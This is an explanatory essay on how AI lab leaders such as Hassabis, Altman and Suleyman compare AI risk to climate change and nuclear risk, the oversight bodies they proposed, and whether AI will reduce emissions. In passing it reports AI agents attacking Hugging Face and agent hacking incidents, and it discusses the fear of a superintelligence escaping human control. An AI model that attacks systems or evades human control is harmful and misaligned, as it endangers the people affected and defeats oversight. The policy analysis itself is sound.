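# How AI lab leaders compare AI risk to climate change

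## What did Demis Hassabis mean by treating AI risk as seriously as climate change?

Since 2023, the heads of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies have cited climate change both to convey how seriously governments should take the dangers of AI and as one of the problems that AI will help to solve. The best-known warning comes from Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. He gave it in an interview that the Guardian published on 24 October 2023, while Britain was preparing to host an international summit on AI safety on 1 and 2 November.

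Hassabis wanted the world to treat AI's dangers "as seriously as other major global challenges, like climate change". DailyAI's *DeepMind’s CEO draws comparison between AI risks and the climate crisis* (2023) also quoted his reason: "It took the international community too long to coordinate an effective global response" to climate change, and people are living with the results. He added, "We can't afford the same delay with AI." He worried that AI might help someone make a biological weapon, and that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, might escape human control. He did not think the systems of 2023 posed that risk, but thought the next few generations might. He also thought AI could be one of the most beneficial inventions ever, as IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* reported.

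Hassabis was warning about a technology he had spent most of his career trying to build. He was a chess prodigy who became a video game developer and then a neuroscientist before co-founding DeepMind in 2010 to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

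### Equal seriousness and the argument from delay

Some coverage overstated Hassabis's claim. For example, the headline of Firstpost's *Google UK’s Head of AI thinks it is an existential threat* continues with "as dangerous as climate change". Hassabis was asking for an equally serious response to both problems, and he did not say which is larger or more likely to reach its worst case.

Climate change is under way and scientists can measure it, whereas catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control, through misuse or through its own behaviour. Nothing of that sort had happened by 2023, and experts disagreed about whether it ever would. A person can still rate the two risks as equally serious. Expected loss is usually calculated by multiplying a risk's probability by its harm, so a one per cent chance of an event that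 kills eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Hassabis based his case on the danger of responding too late rather than on a calculation like this, which would have needed a probability that nobody can supply with confidence.

The argument is that the world coordinated too slowly on climate change, is now living with the consequences, and has less time to act on AI. If those premises are true, governments should start coordinating before the dangerous systems exist.

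The first premise is true only if governments could have agreed earlier and were held back more by a failure to act together than by a lack of knowledge. The dates support Hassabis. In 1988 governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses published climate science for them, and in 1992 they agreed a framework treaty. The Paris Agreement, under which nearly every country sets its own emissions target, came only in 2015. But cost was also an obstacle. In the 1990s solar power cost far more than coal or gas, so switching would have been expensive even for a willing government.

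The second premise is the safest as a claim about the climate. Carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere and warming rises roughly in line with total emissions, so each year of inaction adds to the damage. The premise is harder to apply to AI, because nobody has shown that harm from AI accumulates steadily. The outcome would depend on whether a sufficiently dangerous system appears before the safeguards do, so a five-year delay might do no harm or might be fatal.

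Whether there is less time to address AI risk than there was for climate change depends on forecasts. The Paris Agreement came 27 years after the founding of the IPCC. In a May 2026 interview, Hassabis thought AGI could be four years away or less (Axios, *DeepMind CEO*, 2026). In a talk at Stanford the same month, he put it at around 2030, give or take a year (transcript in McDowell, 2026). AGI would then arrive about seven years after the Guardian interview. The forecast could be wrong, or AGI could arrive on time and prove easy to control. But the premise that there is less time does not depend on AGI alone, since a model could help with a biological weapon well before it matched people at most intellectual work.

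Hassabis's argument also depends on an unstated premise, that people who act early will know what to do. By 1990 it was clear that the main task on climate was to burn less coal, oil and gas. There is no similar agreement on how to reduce AI risk. Hassabis conceded this at Stanford, where he was sure that the leading scientists would not agree on a short list of checks and balances, and thought that a rule made two years earlier would almost certainly have been the wrong one. This uncertainty makes it harder to argue against delay, but governments can still hire experts and learn to test models before they settle on rules. The case for building institutions early is therefore much stronger than the case for writing detailed regulation early.

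AI risk and climate change are both collective action problems, in which all would gain if everyone held back but each has reason not to. A country that cuts its emissions bears the cost itself and shares the benefit with the world. At Stanford, Hassabis described the AI companies' position as a prisoners' dilemma, the standard two-player model of such a problem. In this dilemma, two companies can each take extra time to make a model safe or release it at once. Each does better by releasing, because it gains an advantage if its rival waits and avoids losing ground if its rival releases, but both end up worse off than if both had waited. Hassabis called the result a race to the bottom and wanted some form of government involvement to change it.

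AI risk should be easier to negotiate than climate change in one respect, because fewer parties have to agree. Climate negotiators have to satisfy nearly 200 countries, whereas Hassabis, in remarks Fortune (2026) published in April, counted five or six other leaders in the field plus the Chinese laboratories. A small group can monitor its members more closely and reach an agreement faster. But the companies compete directly, and a lead of a few months is worth a great deal to them.

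### The extinction statement of May 2023

Five months before the interview, Hassabis had signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning that used other comparisons. It urges the world to make a priority of reducing the danger that AI wipes out humanity, "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released the statement on 30 May 2023 with more than 300 signatories, according to Fortune (2023).

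Most of the AI lab leaders relevant to this subject, meaning people who founded or run companies that build the most capable models, signed the statement. They include Hassabis; Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Dario Amodei, chief executive of its rival Anthropic; and Hassabis's DeepMind co-founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, who was then running the start-up Inflection AI. The climate writer and campaigner Bill McKibben and the climate scientist Alan Robock also signed.

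The sentence doesn't mention climate change, but this doesn't imply a ranking, because "such as" introduces examples. McKibben and Robock evidently saw no slight to their own cause. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* suggests why pandemics and nuclear war were chosen. In it, Dan Hendrycks, the organisation's director, recalled that the public had paid no attention to pandemics before COVID-19, and that countries had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Pandemics thus illustrated a danger that catches people off guard, and nuclear war a danger that states had managed to contain. Climate change illustrated neither, because governments had known about it for decades and had handled it badly. That is why it suited Hassabis in October, when he was talking about the consequences of acting late.

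### From a climate panel to nuclear inspectors

Hassabis also suggested a rough order for building new institutions modelled on existing ones. He thought the world should start with a body like the IPCC, which would establish what scientists know about AI and report it to governments. Suleyman and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had proposed a similar panel earlier that month. Next, Hassabis wanted an AI safety equivalent of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, whose member states jointly fund research that none of them would undertake alone. The last step, which might come one day, was a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

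Each step would require more from governments than the last, which makes the sequence politically sensible. A panel needs only their attention and some scientists' time, a laboratory needs their money, and an inspectorate needs the right to enter places that states and companies would rather keep closed. Hassabis cautioned that none of these models applies directly to AI, although all of them offer lessons.

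Hassabis's sequence fits poorly with his argument about delay. The IPCC was already informing governments about climate change during the slow decades he complained of, and for a long time they did little. A scientific panel can remove the excuse of ignorance, but it cannot make anyone act, and Hassabis puts the body with inspection powers last. If AI leaves less time than climate change did, one would expect the inspectors to come sooner.

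### The comparison since 2023

Hassabis has kept the argument about delay. Climate change has gradually dropped out of it.

In February 2025 Hassabis spoke to Axios in Paris, during an international summit at which the United States and Britain declined to sign the joint communiqué. He argued in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* that rules for AI would work only if most nations agreed to them, which the world seemed to find very difficult. "Just look at climate," he said, adding that the lack of cooperation "doesn't bode well". In the 2023 Guardian interview he had presented the slow response to climate change as an error the world could avoid repeating, but in Paris he treated it as evidence that the world might not be able to do better. The later view is more troubling, since urging countries to hurry is of little use if they cannot cooperate. He was no more hopeful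 in the remarks that Fortune published in April 2026, where he wanted more international coordination on safety and called it "very hard with geopolitics as it is today".

Climate change came up again in Hassabis's talk at Stanford in May 2026. The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026) reported that he compared AI to the global precedents for nuclear weapons and climate change. The article paraphrases the comparison without quoting him, so it is hard to tell how much weight he put on it. Elsewhere in the talk, he described climate as one of the challenges that AI would help with. He also returned to the idea of a CERN for AI, which he had recommended in 2023 for safety research. This time he described what he would have done with a magic wand, which was to build AGI itself in a shared research facility of that type, even if it took perhaps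 ten years longer.

Hassabis published his fullest statement, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July 2026. He called for urgent action on the risks that might arise as AGI approaches, and complained that the field and society were not giving themselves time to get the next step right. The essay compares AI to electricity, fire and the Industrial Revolution, but not to climate change. Hassabis also bases his proposed institution on a new model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the American securities industry funds and which polices brokers under federal oversight. Companies would at first volunteer their most advanced AI models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, AI models would have to pass them before entering the American market. The new body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading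 companies if the danger were serious enough.

This reverses the order of 2023, because testing would begin in one country and Hassabis hopes international agreement will grow out of it. The change fits what he had been observing about cooperation between states. It also partly addresses the problem of acting early without knowing the right rules, because the body would revise its tests, perhaps every quarter. But it gives up, at least at first, something he had insisted on in Paris, where he told Axios that the rules had "to be international" or nations would compete. He had also come to think there was very little time. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he wanted the body at work before the end of the year and warned that within 18 months freely available models could pose grave biological and nuclear threats.

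By the autumn, the comparison was with the nuclear industry. Hassabis spoke on 14 October 2026 at the International AI Summit in Dublin, held during Ireland's presidency of the Council of the European Union. The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026) gives that advice in its headline without attributing it to anyone, and the line beneath reports that Hassabis asked for a balance between regulation and opportunity. He also warned about the year's hacking incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. He called them "early warning shots", according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026), and thought that current systems were not yet powerful enough to cause major damage. ABC Color's *Agentes de IA podrían causar “incidentes graves" en uno o dos años* (2026) reported his warning that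 serious incidents could follow within one or two years unless companies and governments strengthened their safety measures.

He had told the Guardian much the same in 2023, saying that current systems are tolerable but the next ones may not be. A sceptic could fairly object that the danger always seems to be one generation ahead. But in Dublin Hassabis could point to incidents that AI systems had already caused, while in 2023 he had to use climate change as his example of a late response.

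## Why did Suleyman look to the climate panel and Altman to the nuclear agency?

Hassabis wanted the world to begin with a body like the IPCC. Five days before his interview appeared, Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt had proposed one in the Financial Times, on 19 October 2023. *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman and Schmidt, 2023) compared institutions without claiming that AI is as great a threat as global warming, so a reader who thinks AI is a much smaller threat could still accept the proposal.

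Suleyman and Schmidt complained that lawmakers did not understand what AI is, how fast it was developing or where the main risks lay. They proposed an International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS), which would regularly assess what AI models can do, what risks they pose and where they might be in three years. Computer scientists and researchers would run it, with no political appointees or diplomats. Like the IPCC, it would do no fundamental research, and it would make no policy proposals. Suleyman and Schmidt thought these limits would keep the panel cheap and free of conflicts of interest. They were writing for the British summit two weeks later and called the panel "above all achievable", which helps to explain why they gave it such a limited role.

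While promoting his book *The Coming Wave* that September, Suleyman argued that governments should license powerful AI systems, and cited the strict licensing that has made aircraft so safe. He saw no real harm from AI at that stage, but told Axios, in *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, that he would "rather we act too early and slow down some innovation" than delay. The panel would have given regulators the facts they needed before they acted.

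The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, published a fuller version on 27 October. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) had seven authors, including Schmidt and Dario Amodei. They wanted a panel of experts from companies, universities, governments and civil society, with stable funding and a remit confined to safety and security. The panel would also improve benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models, and help to produce measures where none existed. That goes a little further than summarising other people's science, but an IPCC task force does similar work by writing the methods countries use to count their emissions. The seven left the hardest matters for later discussion: who would pay, how to persuade enough countries to join, and how to keep the panel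 out of political controversy.

### How the IPCC works, and where the analogy fails

The IPCC's authority comes from a slow, laborious procedure. Experts draft an outline for each report, and the member governments approve it. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and a bureau of elected scientists chooses among them. The authors, whom the IPCC does not pay, read the published research and write a first draft for outside experts to review. A second draft goes to experts and governments, and the authors must answer every comment in writing. Finally, government delegates meet the authors and approve a short summary for policymakers line by line. For the 2021 volume on the physical science, 234 authors cited more than 14,000 studies and dealt with more than 78,000 comments.

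Suleyman and Schmidt ruled out diplomats, and so left out the climate panel's step in which governments approve the text line by line. This step is the most political part of the procedure, and it lets oil-exporting states haggle over wording. It also makes the findings hard for governments to disown, because they have all agreed to the text. An AI panel without this step could write faster and more bluntly, but it would have less influence over the governments it advised.

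A bigger problem with the analogy is access to evidence. Climate science is mostly public. Universities and public agencies run most of the satellites, weather stations and computer models, and reviewers can look up the paper behind a claim. AI companies hold much of the key evidence about AI, including unreleased models, internal test results and records of misuse. UNRIC's *AI explained*, a guide from the UN's information centre for western Europe, reports that they also carry out many of the safety assessments of their own products. An AI panel modelled on the IPCC would therefore depend on these companies for much of its evidence.

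Suleyman and Schmidt saw the difficulty, but thought a trusted panel would give companies somewhere to report even before any law required it, and that sharing would come to be expected. If a company withheld full access, the panel would collect whatever information was public. Suleyman and colleagues added that the panel should protect companies' intellectual property so that companies would feel comfortable sharing in detail.

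This might work with companies that want to cooperate, but the panel would have no recourse against one that doesn't. A company also has the most reason to hold back its most worrying results. Confidentiality would prevent outsiders from checking any finding that rested on a company's secrets, whereas anyone can check an IPCC finding against the published studies.

The other weakness is speed. The IPCC's sixth round of reports began in 2015 and ended in March 2023. An AI panel on the same timetable would have started two years before Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and finished six days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Long gaps matter less in climate science because its main findings change little between reports. Suleyman and Schmidt asked for "regular" evaluations without specifying an interval. A panel can publish more often than the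 IPCC, though with less time for review, so this weakness is easier to fix than the lack of access.

Norman Lewis, a writer for the online magazine Spiked, thought the idea alarmist. In *AI hysteria is out of control*, he blamed the experts for the most outlandish claims about AI and called their apocalypticism "both unhinged and self-serving". He thought that governments had created the IPCC to end debate, and that an AI version would give weight to the most fearful voices and move decisions out of public view.

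Parts of Lewis's criticism are wrong. Lewis wrote that the panel would regulate AI, but its proposers had not given it that power. Nor does the IPCC end debate, since it publishes its reviewers' objections along with the authors' replies. Lewis also thought that AI with any agency of its own was "a million miles away", but less than three years later, AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*). Still, Lewis had reason to ask who would do the assessing. Of the seven people who signed the Carnegie proposal, two ran AI companies and a third had run Google. A panel that relies on companies for its evidence could easily start to adopt their judgements as well.

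### Altman's nuclear comparison

Sam Altman had chosen a different model five months earlier. On 22 May he published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) with Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist. They thought AI could conceivably outdo experts in most fields within ten years and produce as much as one of the largest corporations. They argued that "we can't just be reactive" because such systems might threaten human existence, and they cited nuclear energy as the usual example of a technology with this kind of risk.

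Altman and two OpenAI colleagues expected that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. The agency could inspect systems, test them against safety standards, require audits and restrict how the systems were used. Companies could first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then put it into law. Models below the threshold would need no licences or audits.

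Two days later, Altman told an audience at University College London that the world should treat the largest systems, those that might give rise to superintelligence, at least "as seriously as we treat nuclear material" (Kahn, 2023, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk*). His remark is closer to Hassabis's than the Suleyman and Schmidt article is, because Altman and Hassabis were both saying how seriously to treat AI. Altman's standard was stricter in practice, because states guard and count nuclear material but have mostly let emissions rise. But he applied it only to the largest future systems, and in the same talk he said it would be a shame to stop the development of open-source AI.

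Altman had gone further in 2015, when he called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", a line the technology newsletter Platformer quoted in 2026. This implies that he saw it as a greater threat than climate change, but only as a cause of extinction, and most climate scientists mainly fear other effects of warming.

An inspectorate would commit governments to far more than a panel would, because governments can ignore a panel's reports. Inspectors need a right of entry, a rule on who must admit them, and a penalty for refusal, all of which take time to negotiate. The IAEA dates from 1957, according to *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA* in International Business Times. But its power to inspect most countries rests on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force only in 1970.

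Nuclear inspectors can also measure physical materials, uranium and plutonium, and the bomb-grade forms are hard to make. OpenAI hoped that governments could track computing power and energy use for AI. That could work while a large model is being trained, which takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. It would be much less useful once the model exists, because anyone who obtains the file can copy it.

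OpenAI's proposal requires an agency with authority over the most powerful states in its field, and the IAEA has never had that authority. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full inspections only of countries that have given up nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers it recognises accept inspections voluntarily and decide which sites to offer. They include the United States and China, where the leading AI companies are based. If AI inspections copied this system exactly, they would therefore be strictest in the countries with the least to inspect.

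Suleyman and Schmidt wanted something governments could start within weeks, and they thought the immediate obstacle was ignorance. Altman was describing systems nobody had built, so he could propose strong powers without asking anyone to accept them yet. The proposals are compatible, since inspectors would need tests and thresholds that a scientific panel could help develop. Neither proposal would have restricted anything OpenAI or Suleyman's Inflection AI was selling in 2023.

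### What governments built

By December 2026, governments had set up two scientific bodies that resemble the IPCC and no AI counterpart to the IAEA.

The older of the two produces the International AI Safety Report. The countries at the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park gave it a mandate to summarise the evidence on the capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, chairs it. The first full edition came out in January 2025, according to the law firm Wiggin's *International AI Safety Report published*, and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second, and 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) states that the independent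 experts had full discretion over it.

This report is close to what Suleyman and Schmidt wanted. Scientists write it, its subject is safety, and governments do not negotiate the text. The team also publishes shorter updates between the yearly editions, which partly addresses the problem of speed. One of these, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), states that the national advisers gave only technical feedback and that the report endorses no particular policy. However, evidence can be hard to separate from advice. IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, described the 2026 edition as recommending that developers layer several methods of managing risk.

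The report differs from IPAIS mainly in how it is organised. The Carnegie proposal called for IPAIS to be a new, fully independent organisation with its own funding. The British government commissioned the report, whose secretariat works inside the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A change of priorities in London could therefore weaken the report, whatever the other countries wanted.

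The UN's body has a firmer official basis. Member states promised a panel in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, and the General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members to three-year terms in February 2026. They come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington. The panel must report every year. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and UN News (2026) describes their role as "scientific rather than regulatory".

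Bengio chairs this panel too, jointly with Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. The panel released a preliminary report in time for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of member states in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, drew the same lesson from the report that Hassabis had drawn from climate change. He warned that "the cost of waiting is rising" and, in remarks the United Nations published with the report, urged leaders to act together without delay.

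The UN panel covers AI's opportunities and impacts as well as its risks, whereas the Carnegie proposal would have left everything except safety and security to others. The wider remit gives poorer countries more reason to take part, since many worry less about losing control of AI than about being left without it. It also leaves less room for the technical questions that IPAIS was meant to answer. Neither the UN panel nor the safety report can compel a company to open its models or records, so both still face the problem of access that Suleyman and Schmidt hoped trust would solve.

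### Suleyman's position in 2026

Suleyman joined Microsoft in 2024 and now leads its model development as chief executive of Microsoft AI. His focus has shifted from what governments should know about AI to when companies should stop developing it. In December 2025 he promised that Microsoft would not continue with a system that had "the potential to run away from us", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025). In September 2026 he published a code of conduct for the company's models, built around human control and a clear chain of command.

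Suleyman put his view most bluntly in an interview with Axios on 30 November 2026. "If we can't align it we should not build it," he said, meaning that a company should stop work on any AI that it cannot reliably make serve human interests (The News International, *Microsoft executives draw a red line*, 2026). He also wants containment to become a branch of engineering. His website introduces his essay *AI Containment: 10 practical steps* with a call for "provable verification", which would replace a developer's assurances with proof.

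A promise to stop is stronger than anything in the IPAIS proposal, but for now Microsoft would decide for itself whether a system had failed the test. Suleyman has accepted the need for outside scrutiny, telling Herrera in September that coordination between the companies "means disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties". IPAIS was supposed to be such a party, but three years after proposing it, he still listed finding a neutral third party among the obstacles.

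## Will AI solve climate change, as lab leaders say?

AI lab leaders also say AI will help solve climate change, though they differ in how much they promise. The most modest claim is that AI can make existing equipment work better and speed up research, and there is already evidence for it. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind showed machine learning could raise the economic value of wind power by 20 per cent, because the grid then relies less on standby plants. DeepMind's GNoME tool has also identified more than two million theoretical crystal structures. Some might lead to better batteries, but laboratories still have to make and test them.

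Altman made a stronger claim at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 2 May 2024, when he answered criticism of AI's carbon footprint. He said it "would be a massive win" if training powerful AI took "even 1% of the world's electricity" and the AI then helped people find carbon-free energy or capture carbon better, as Eastwood reported in *Sam Altman believes AI will change the world (and everything else)*. He made the same case about fusion in Berlin in February 2025. PPC Land's *OpenAI CEO defends AI energy consumption for climate solutions* quotes him as saying that gigawatts of power for AI would be worth it if AI discovered cheap fusion and the world could "very quickly" replace its fossil-fuel plants.

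In his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, Altman no longer made the prediction conditional. He listed "fixing the climate", along with a space colony and the discovery of all of physics, among the triumphs that "will eventually become commonplace" (Capital Brief, *Altman's AI utopia*). He based his confidence on the technology's progress, writing, "Deep learning works, and we will solve the remaining problems" (quoted in Axios, *Altman's hazy AI utopia*, 2024). He set no date for fixing the climate, which makes the prediction hard to test.

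In April 2025, Hassabis said he did not expect the world to solve climate change "in any other way, other than more technology", including new kinds of energy developed with AI's help. He doubted that people would act together quickly enough, and compared AI to the cavalry (Perrigo, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, 2025). His argument is as much about politics as about AI, and follows from the pessimism about international cooperation that he had voiced in Paris two months earlier.

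Eric Schmidt was blunter. On 1 October 2024, he spoke at an energy summit held by a think tank he funds, according to Disconnect's *Silicon Valley is sacrificing the climate for AI*. He predicted that the world would miss its climate goals anyway "because we're not organized to do it", and that AI's enormous needs would outweigh any efficiency gains, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. He would rather bet on AI to solve the problem than hold it back. But missing the goals by less is better because warming rises with total emissions, so Schmidt's bet makes sense only if AI eventually prevents more emissions than it causes.

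### How much AI could save

In April 2025 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich countries on energy, estimated that AI could prevent 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2035 if industry, transport and buildings widely adopted existing AI tools. That is around 5 per cent of energy-related emissions in that year, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025). According to the IEA's *AI and climate change*, such tools can save around 10 per cent of the energy a building uses for heating and cooling by controlling them better, and can make vehicles 5 to 10 per cent more efficient by improving routes and driving.

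The result depends on wide adoption. The IEA saw no momentum that would ensure this, and warned that the effect could be marginal even in 2035. Many firms lack the data, digital equipment or skills. People might also respond in ways that cancel the savings, such as giving up the bus for a self-driving car, which economists call a rebound effect.

Nicholas Stern, the economist who led the British government's 2006 review of climate change, and his co-authors estimated that AI could cut emissions by much more, 3.2 to 5.4 GtCO2e a year by 2035. One GtCO2e is a billion tonnes of greenhouse gases, counted as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.

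Stern and colleagues studied three sectors that produce nearly half the world's emissions. They assumed that new products spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills. They placed each product on its curve by rating how affordable, attractive and accessible it was. They then judged how much AI would improve those ratings by 2035, used the curve to find the new market share, and converted the difference into emissions. For power and cars, they also estimated how much more efficiently people would use the equipment.

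| Sector | What AI is assumed to achieve by 2035 | Saving, GtCO2e a year |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Solar and wind plants deliver up to 20 per cent more of their potential output | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Alternative proteins reach 18–33 per cent of the market, or 27–50 per cent in the most ambitious case, instead of about 8–14 per cent | 0.9–3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | People share more journeys, and adoption of electric vehicles is 25–28 percentage points higher | 0.5–0.6 |

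Food accounts for nearly all of the gap between the low and high totals. The high total requires alternative proteins to take half of the meat and dairy market within nine years. AI might well find a better-tasting protein, but farmers, regulators and diners would all have to move very fast. The power figure also looks optimistic. The weather largely determines how much electricity a wind or solar plant produces, so AI can add to it mainly by reducing equipment downtime and the power that grids waste.

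Stern and colleagues compared these savings with the 0.4 to 1.6 GtCO2e a year that they expected data centres to add, and concluded that AI would cut emissions by more than it added. That would still be true without any savings from food. Without the power savings as well, the remaining 0.5 to 0.6 GtCO2e would offset only the lower estimates of what data centres add. The comparison leaves out rebound effects and any use of AI that raises emissions in other industries, such as helping companies find oil.

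Google and the Boston Consulting Group had estimated that AI could cut emissions by 5 to 10 per cent by 2030, while Microsoft and the accounting firm PwC had estimated 1.5 to 4 per cent. Stern and colleagues pointed out that companies selling AI had conducted these studies, without peer review or full disclosure of their methods. Stern and colleagues' own data are not openly available either.

None of these estimates shows AI "fixing the climate". The IEA's 1,400 million tonnes is about 4 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from burning fuel in 2024. Even Stern and colleagues found that AI would take their three sectors only 36 per cent of the way from current pledges to an ambitious path. IEA analysts wrote in RiEnergia that fears that AI would sharply accelerate climate change were overstated, as were hopes that AI alone would solve it.

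Altman and Hassabis could fairly reply that these estimates leave out the advances they are counting on. The IEA excluded breakthroughs, and Stern and colleagues considered AI as it was in 2025, and it has improved a great deal since. New inventions matter. Stern and colleagues cite an IEA finding that almost half of the emissions cuts needed for net zero by 2050 will come from technologies still at the prototype or demonstration stage. No one can predict the size of a breakthrough, so these estimates don't disprove the strongest claims. They still make it unlikely that AI will solve climate change by 2035, because even a fusion design that worked tomorrow would take years to engineer and build.

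### What the data centres emit

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projected 950 TWh for 2030. If we round that up to 1,000 TWh to avoid understating the growth, the increase is 515 TWh.

To convert this into emissions, one needs to know how much carbon dioxide the average unit of electricity causes. The IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026) gives 435 grams per kilowatt-hour for 2025 and forecasts 360 grams for 2030, as grids become cleaner. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, so at the 2030 average each one causes 0.36 million tonnes:

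515 TWh × 0.36 million tonnes per TWh ≈ 185 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year

At the 2025 average, the figure would be 224 million tonnes. Either figure is small beside the potential savings. The lower one is 3 to 6 per cent of the total that Stern and colleagues calculated and about 13 per cent of the 1,400 million tonnes that the IEA thinks possible. Achieving that share of the IEA's savings would offset the growth in data centre emissions between 2025 and 2030. The savings estimates are for 2035, when the IEA expects all data centres to emit around 350 million tonnes, a quarter of the savings it thinks possible.

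The average could understate data centres' emissions. Some American developers are building their own gas plants because they cannot get a grid connection soon enough, and the IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of such capacity by 2030. But even if coal supplied all the growth, at roughly a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the extra emissions would be about 515 million tonnes, still well below 1,400 million. The calculation also leaves out the manufacture of chips, steel and cement. *Power-hungry AI data centres seen driving demand for fossil fuels*, from e-mc2.gr, notes the same omission in the IEA's own figures. On the other hand, the calculation counts all the growth of data centres, some of which has nothing to do with AI.

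A bigger worry is that AI's energy use is more certain than the savings. Companies are already building the data centres, whereas the savings depend on thousands of factories, landlords and power companies changing how they work. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent in 2025 alone. In an IEA survey, energy companies said a lack of digital skills was their biggest barrier to using more AI. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* described a widening gap between the two.

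AI could also raise emissions by making the world richer. The IEA estimated in 2026 that faster economic growth due to AI could increase global energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in 2035. Known uses of AI could save about 3 per cent of the energy that consumers use, if companies overcome the barriers to adopting them. The percentages have slightly different bases, but they are close enough that growth could cancel most or all of the savings. The effect on the climate would depend on how clean the energy was. The IEA also found that energy policy and technology affect demand far more than growth driven by AI does.

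### Altman's one per cent

The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. Altman's 1 per cent would be 286 TWh. All data centres used 1.7 per cent, but besides running AI they store files, stream films and run ordinary websites.

The IEA's summary does not give a total for AI alone, but its projections can be used to estimate an upper limit for data centres that specialise in AI. The IEA expects their consumption to triple between 2025 and 2030, which means adding twice what they used in 2025. It expects all data centres together to add 465 TWh over the same period. Unless consumption by ordinary data centres falls, the AI-focused ones used at most about 233 TWh in 2025, or 0.8 per cent of the world's electricity, and they could use up to 2 per cent by 2030. AI was therefore probably still below Altman's 1 per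 cent in 2025, though some AI also runs in ordinary data centres, and it could pass that level within a few years. Altman was talking only about the electricity used to train AI models, not to run them.

Power stations emit about 13,900 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, so generating 1 per cent of their output emits roughly 139 million tonnes. If AI brought forward the end of power station emissions by one year, it would prevent as much carbon dioxide as a century of that electricity use would emit. Altman was right that this would be a massive win, but his remark is close to a truism, since almost any research budget looks small compared with the benefit of solving climate change. It is harder to estimate how likely AI is to succeed, and how much sooner than people would have managed without it.

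AI is also less likely to reduce emissions overall as its electricity use grows. By June 2025, Altman was saying that a "significant fraction" of the Earth's electricity should go to running AI, Al-Sibai's *Sam Altman Says “Significant Fraction” of Earth’s Total Electricity Should Go* reported. He may have had a much cleaner grid in mind. With the present mix of power stations, generating a tenth of the world's electricity would cause about 1,390 million tonnes of emissions a year, enough to cancel all the savings the IEA estimates. Altman acknowledged the problem at Davos in January 2024, when he said that AI would itself need an energy breakthrough and hoped for fusion and cheaper solar power, Popular Science's *Sam Altman* reported.

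In February 2026 Altman defended AI's energy use by comparing it to that of people. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*). Critics called this dehumanising. Altman also accepted that concern about AI's power demand was fair, and he wanted nuclear, wind and solar power to expand rapidly (Newser, *Altman*).

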